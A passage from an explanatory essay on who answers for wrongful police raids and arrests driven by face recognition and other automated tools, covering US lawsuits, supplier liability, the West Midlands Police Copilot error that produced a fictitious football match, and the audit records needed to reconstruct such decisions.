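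Only indirect evidence supports requiring reviewers to explain their decisions in writing. In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported that people made fewer automation bias errors when they expected to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Written reasons might have a similar effect if someone reads them. But they can also become routine, as in Oregon, where many ICE arrest reports used nearly identical wording.

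The questions on the form could matter a great deal. An analyst asked "Why do you believe this is the same person?" may just list the similarities that the software has already found. She would have to think harder if the form asked what would prove the match wrong and whether anyone had checked. Weller's analyst could have written that an alibi would rule him out, which would have given the detective a reason to call his employer.

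## Who answers for a wrongful raid

After police break down the door of Weller's old flat, his sister might demand that somebody take responsibility. She could be asking for an explanation of how her home ended up on a warrant, money for the door and the fright, punishment for whoever was careless, or a change in procedure so that it does not happen to anyone else.

Achieving one of these aims does not guarantee the others. A city can pay a settlement without admitting what went wrong, and a police force can dismiss a detective while its analysts keep searching the same way. The aims can also conflict, because an analyst who fears for her job has a reason to say little about how she chose a face. American aviation addresses this problem by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. Police could use a similar system for false matches.

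### Whether automation leaves nobody responsible

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". He started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing roughly what their actions will lead to. The operator of a traditional machine can know this because the machine does what it was designed to do. But a learning system's behaviour comes partly from its training, and nobody can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that when such a system causes harm, it may be unfair to blame anyone.

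The raid on the flat happened because several people decided to rely on the software's output. Each of them could have asked for more evidence, even though nobody could have predicted that the software would rank Weller fourth.

The premise about control is also too strict. A manager who sets a delivery schedule that drivers can meet only by speeding does not know which driver will crash, but she is partly responsible when one does. Likewise, a police chief who knows that one lead in seven is wrong, and lets officers raid homes without corroboration, knows that they will raid innocent people. The people who chose the tool, set the score that triggers an alert and decided how many reviewers to employ are therefore answerable. They are answerable even if they never measured the error rate, because they decided to use the tool without measuring it.

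This reply is weaker when a system fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, or when many people each made a small, excusable mistake. But compensation need not depend on blame. Employers already pay for many accidents their workers cause, even when the employers themselves did nothing wrong.

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, worries that blame will fall on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, a human operator absorbs the blame for a system they hardly controlled, which protects the system's reputation. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame although an indicator light had misled them about a stuck valve.

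After a wrongful raid, the analyst and the officer who signed the affidavit are the most likely to be blamed. They may deserve some of the blame, as Weller's detective does for leaving the face search out of the affidavit. But punishing the detective would not stop the analysis centre from sending out one name without the other nineteen faces from the search.

### Suing the officer

An American who wants compensation for a wrongful arrest by city or state police usually sues the officer under Section 1983, a federal civil rights law. The officer seldom pays personally. In a 2014 study of police misconduct cases in large American jurisdictions, the law professor Joanna Schwartz found that officers had paid 0.02% of the money plaintiffs received, and their employers or insurers had paid nearly all the rest. Even a successful lawsuit may therefore do little to punish anyone.

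Winning a lawsuit against an officer is difficult because a warrant that looks valid normally protects the officer, and qualified immunity can too. Porcha Woodruff's case shows how the defence works. The facts below come from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

In January 2023 a man told Detroit police that a gunman had taken his car after he spent several hours with a woman he had just met. Officer LaShauntia Oliver obtained petrol station footage of a woman returning his phone, and a police investigator used software to search for her face. The image was poor, and a hat hid her forehead, eyebrows and hairline. The software returned 73 candidates. The investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, though there is no evidence of how, and a colleague and a manager agreed with his choice.

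Police had another way to identify the woman. The day before the line-up, a man they had arrested in the stolen car said that she was a Facebook friend of his called Trinidad. But the victim then picked out Woodruff's eight-year-old mugshot. Oliver applied for a warrant, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved it.

Three officials approved Woodruff's arrest. When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody on 16 February, she realised at once that police had the wrong woman, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Oliver says she told her superior, who said to go ahead with a short interview. She says she then tried to reach the prosecutors but couldn't. The magistrate told her that only a prosecutor or a judge could dismiss the warrant. Woodruff was released on bail that evening and went to a hospital, which treated her for contractions until about three in the morning. At a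 hearing in late February, a different prosecutor said he had no information about a mistake. The charges lasted until 7 March, 19 days after the arrest.

Oliver tried to help, but two days after the arrest she also applied for a warrant for Woodruff's phone records. The application again did not mention the pregnancy.

Woodruff sued Oliver, arguing that the affidavit for her arrest had left out the age of the photograph, her pregnancy and a tattoo. Judge Judith Levy ruled for Oliver because Woodruff had not shown that Oliver left anything out knowingly or recklessly. Another detective had chosen the photograph, and Oliver did not know about the pregnancy when she wrote the affidavit. The tattoo was Woodruff's strongest argument, since Oliver had read a police record that listed one on Woodruff's arm and had seen none on the woman in the footage. Levy thought leaving it out may have been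 negligent but was not reckless, and that the tattoo might have been too small to see or out of view.

Woodruff also argued that a visit to her home would have cleared her, but courts judge whether a warrant looks valid by what is in the affidavit, not by what further investigation would have found.

Levy did not decide whether a match followed by a line-up amounts to probable cause. The ACLU had argued in a brief that it does not, but Levy would not rule on the argument because Woodruff declined to adopt it. The decision therefore does not establish that such evidence is enough for an arrest.

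In a footnote, Levy added that Oliver would probably have had immunity anyway, because no earlier case had warned officers against relying on face recognition in this way. This reasoning can become circular, because officers keep their immunity until a court rules against a practice, and a court that grants immunity need not rule on the practice. In Alain Vizcay Osorio's case, the Kentucky judge avoided the problem by relying on older decisions about false statements and unreliable evidence.

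### Suing the city

Cities do not have qualified immunity, but under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978) they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation, so one officer's mistake is not enough. A city is liable for poor training only if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights.

Detroit used this defence against Michael Oliver, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2019 after a face match. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the city argued in a motion that Oliver had not proved that any policy, custom or practice caused the harm. It withdrew the motion in March 2024 during negotiations, and the case settled that August.

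Under this rule, a good written policy can help the city more than the victim. If a city tells officers that a match is only a lead, a plaintiff can use the policy as evidence that an officer should have known better, but the city can say that the officer disobeyed it. The plaintiff then has to prove that officers routinely ignore the policy, which requires records of many other searches. Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams dealt with this by requiring an audit of old cases.

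### Suing the federal government

Section 1983 does not cover federal agents. Lawsuits against them personally rest on *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), which the Supreme Court has since refused to extend to most new situations, including a claim against a Border Patrol agent in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). Someone whose home ICE enters by mistake may therefore have to sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Martin v. United States* (2025) explains that the Act allows claims for injuries caused by federal employees at work.

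The main recent case involved a navigation device rather than AI. Before dawn on 18 October 2017, an FBI tactical team broke down the door of Trina Martin's home in Atlanta and set off a stun grenade. Agents handcuffed her partner, Toi Cliatt, while her seven-year-old son was in another room. The man they wanted lived three houses away, on a different street.

The team leader, Lawrence Guerra, blamed his personal GPS. He also had Google Maps on his phone and text alerts giving the suspect's location every 15 minutes, according to the Cato Institute's *Martin v. United States Brief*, which supports the family. Nobody checked the house number before going in. The agents soon noticed that Cliatt did not look like the suspect, apologised and left.

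After federal agents raided two wrong homes in Collinsville, Illinois, Congress tried to address such raids by amending the Federal Tort Claims Act in 1974. The Act generally bars claims for deliberate wrongs such as assault and false arrest, but the amendment allows those claims over the actions of federal law enforcement officers. Congress kept a separate bar on claims over decisions that involve discretion about policy.

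The lower courts dismissed the family's lawsuit, but the Supreme Court unanimously revived it in June 2025. According to SCOTUSblog's *Martin v. United States*, the Court held that the government could not avoid liability by arguing that federal law overrides state law in such cases, but that the 1974 amendment did not remove the exception for discretion. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether that exception applied.

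On 7 October 2026 the appeals court held that its own precedents still protected the government, but it let the claim against Guerra continue. A jury could find that he "failed to engage in reasonable efforts to avoid error", according to CBS News' *Appeals court allows Atlanta family to pursue FBI agent over mistaken raid*. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta family can sue FBI agent over wrong-house raid, court rules* adds that phone location records did not support parts of his testimony about his preparations, and that he threw the GPS away shortly after the raid.

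All three judges urged the full appeals court to reconsider the precedents, arguing that careless mistakes during an operation differ from deliberate policy decisions. The family's lawyers planned to ask for that review. No court has awarded the family anything in the nine years since the raid.

The exception for discretion also gives agencies a reason to keep their rules vague. It does not protect an employee who breaks a mandatory instruction, because the instruction left him no choice. If the FBI required agents to read out the house number before entering, a family could sue when the agents failed to read it. Leaving the method to each agent's judgement makes a lawsuit harder. The exception might be an even bigger obstacle after a raid based on an address score, since the government could call its reliance on the score a policy decision.

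### Whether the supplier should pay

Software contracts often shift responsibility to the customer. The supplier may refuse to guarantee that the output is accurate, cap its liability at roughly the contract price, and require the customer to check the results. Some contracts also make the customer cover the supplier's costs if someone else sues. A warning that a match is only a lead has a similar effect, because the company can point to it when police rely on the match alone. After the Minab strike, Palantir likewise said it was not responsible for the underlying data.

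A contract binds only the parties to it, so Weller could still sue the company that made the face search software, but he would need other legal grounds. Section 1983 rarely applies to a company that only sells a tool. If he claimed that the software was defective, the company would reply that the detective's decision caused his arrest. American courts also disagree about when software counts as a product under liability law.

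The case for making suppliers liable is that they know more than anyone about how their systems fail and can correct a fault for every customer at once. Having to pay for errors would give them a stronger reason to do so. Liability would also give victims someone to sue when the officer is immune and the city's written policy appears sound. The argument is particularly strong when the supplier keeps its method secret, as Intrado did with its threat scores, because the police then cannot check it properly.

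However, police choose the image and decide what to do with the result. In Robert Dillon's case, an officer photographed a screen with his phone, and in Nick's case, the software was right about whose face was in the picture. A company that had to pay for every wrongful arrest might withdraw a useful product. Police might also take less care if someone else paid for their mistakes.

These examples suggest dividing liability by what each party controls. A supplier could answer for known faults, missing warnings and false claims about accuracy, and an agency for the images it uses and the raids it authorises. Liability would still be hard to divide if a map did not show how old an address record was and an officer did not ask, because both the supplier and the officer would have contributed to the error.

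In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Evolv of exaggerating how well its weapon scanners distinguish weapons from harmless objects. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts but did not compensate people whom guards had searched.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if nobody proves that they were careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and manufacturers cannot exclude this liability by contract. But it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Weller's sister might recover the cost of her door if she could show that a defect caused the raid, but the directive does not count a night in a cell as damage in itself.

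### The football match that never took place

In England, an AI error in a police intelligence report contributed to a chief constable's departure. The case involved a ban on football fans rather than a raid, but officials relied on the report much as a magistrate relies on an affidavit.

In autumn 2025 West Midlands Police was preparing for a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 5 September the force's intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in Britain. The search produced a match against West Ham United that had never happened. According to a letter to MPs from the chief constable, Guildford (2026), the manager emailed the result that day to the silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, and briefed senior officers on it on 17 September. On 24 October the fictitious match appeared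 in a written report to the city's safety advisory group.

By then the false match had been circulating inside the force for seven weeks. Anyone could have exposed it by looking up West Ham's results, since the club had played the Greek team Olympiacos on the date in the report.

The invented match probably had little effect on the ban. Cooke (2026), then the chief inspector of constabulary, established in *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* that the advisory group had already recommended on 16 October that Maccabi fans receive no tickets, and that the police did not mention the match at that meeting.

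The police account of disorder at Maccabi's 2024 match in Amsterdam mattered much more. The force had planned to admit the visiting fans until it looked into those events. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) says some key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. These claims were more believable than an invented match, which is easy to disprove, because they exaggerated real events.

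Cooke found eight inaccuracies in the October report, including a claim that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told him that one person, a Maccabi fan, had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. He blamed confirmation bias and found no evidence that antisemitism had played a part. The force had not put all the material through its intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report.

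The police had grounds for concern, including intelligence that some local people had called on others to "arm themselves". The committee accepted that the risk was genuine but concluded that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on its information.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report, and repeated this to MPs on 6 January 2026. But another interviewee told the inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote that he had learned about Copilot only on 9 January, and apologised.

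After Cooke published his findings on 14 January, the home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford. He retired two days later, blaming a "political and media frenzy". The Independent's *Ex-West Midlands Police chief could still face conduct probe despite retirement* reports that the local police commissioner could have dismissed Guildford but did not, and that Guildford was expected to receive his full pension. The Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* reports that he also received £57,800. His retirement met a public demand for consequences but did not establish whether he had broken any rule.

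The police watchdog for England and Wales, the IOPC, is now considering that question. In August 2026 it announced that it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings, and that Guildford may have failed to ensure that anyone scrutinised the report properly. It has made no findings. The investigation covers senior officers as well as the employee who used the software, which partly addresses Elish's concern.

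National practice has changed too. In June 2026 Alex Murray, head of the national centre Police.AI, said he had intervened to stop some forces from using commercial AI tools for court statements and similar work, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, which cites the Financial Times. The pause was still in place in late August, when Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026) discussed it. It covers only some uses of generative AI, and Murray still supports using AI to review security footage and other digital evidence.

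Murray also said that every force's policy tells staff to check everything Copilot produces. Such a rule achieves little unless it specifies who checks the output and against what. In October the IOPC warned that officers could commit misconduct without realising it if their force's AI policy is unclear or badly communicated. Disciplining an officer for breaking a rule that nobody explained would not hold to account the people who failed to explain it.

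### What the records have to contain

Outsiders can assign responsibility only if they can reconstruct the decision. In Birmingham, the officer who spoke to the Dutch police turned his handwritten notes into an email eight days later and then threw the notes away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said. A useful log would contain at least the following.

| Record | What it would help to establish |
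|---|---|
| Tool, version and settings | Whether it suited the task |
| Original image or question, and any edits | Whether the input was good enough |
| Every candidate or answer, with scores | How strong the alternatives were |
| Each reviewer's name, first judgement and reasons | Whether the reviews were independent |
| Times when each reviewer opened and decided the case | Whether there was time for a real check |
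| Source and date of every address or other record | Whether the information was out of date |
| What each person passed on, and later corrections | Where a warning or doubt disappeared |

People have to make these records at the time. Asking a chatbot afterwards how it reached an answer is no substitute because it may invent the explanation too, as Police Professional points out.

Few American police agencies seem ready to decide who answers for a wrongful raid. The National Policing Institute's *American Policing Is Adopting AI Faster Than It Can Govern It* (2026) describes a Microsoft-hosted meeting of police leaders from more than a dozen agencies. Of these agencies, 83% had formally deployed an AI tool and 61% had put someone in charge of governing AI, but the institute found that appointing someone did not settle what an audit trail should contain or what happens when an output is wrong.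 The sample is too small to represent the country.

In the United States, *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires prosecutors to give the defence evidence that is favourable to the defendant and could affect the outcome. Courts have disagreed about whether that includes the details of a face search. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused a convicted man's claim to the other photographs the software had returned, because he could not show they would have changed the result. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeals court ordered prosecutors to disclose how the software worked and how often it made errors. The New Jersey approach makes more sense, since a defendant can hardly show that photographs would have helped him before he has seen them.

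Washington State requires agencies that used face recognition on a defendant to tell the defendant before trial. Since January 2026, California has required police who use AI to help write a report to disclose this, keep the first draft and record who used the tool.

The EU's AI Act will require more detailed logs for remote face recognition. The logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. These rules are among those delayed until December 2027. The Act does not clearly require a record of the candidates a reviewer rejected or of how long the review took. The Law Enforcement Directive already requires police to log who consulted personal data, when and why.

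Detailed logs reduce privacy. Keeping all 73 candidates from the Woodruff search means keeping a list of 72 other people whom software once linked to a carjacking. Agencies can restrict access and delete logs after a fixed time, but the AI Act's six-month minimum for users of high-risk systems is too short, since Kimberlee Williams's wrongful arrest took almost five years to come to light.

Disclosure duties in criminal cases also don't help people whom police raid but never charge. Weller's lawyer could ask for the face search while the prosecution lasted. His sister lived in the home where police broke down the door, but she was never a defendant, so she would probably have to sue or file a public records request to see the search.
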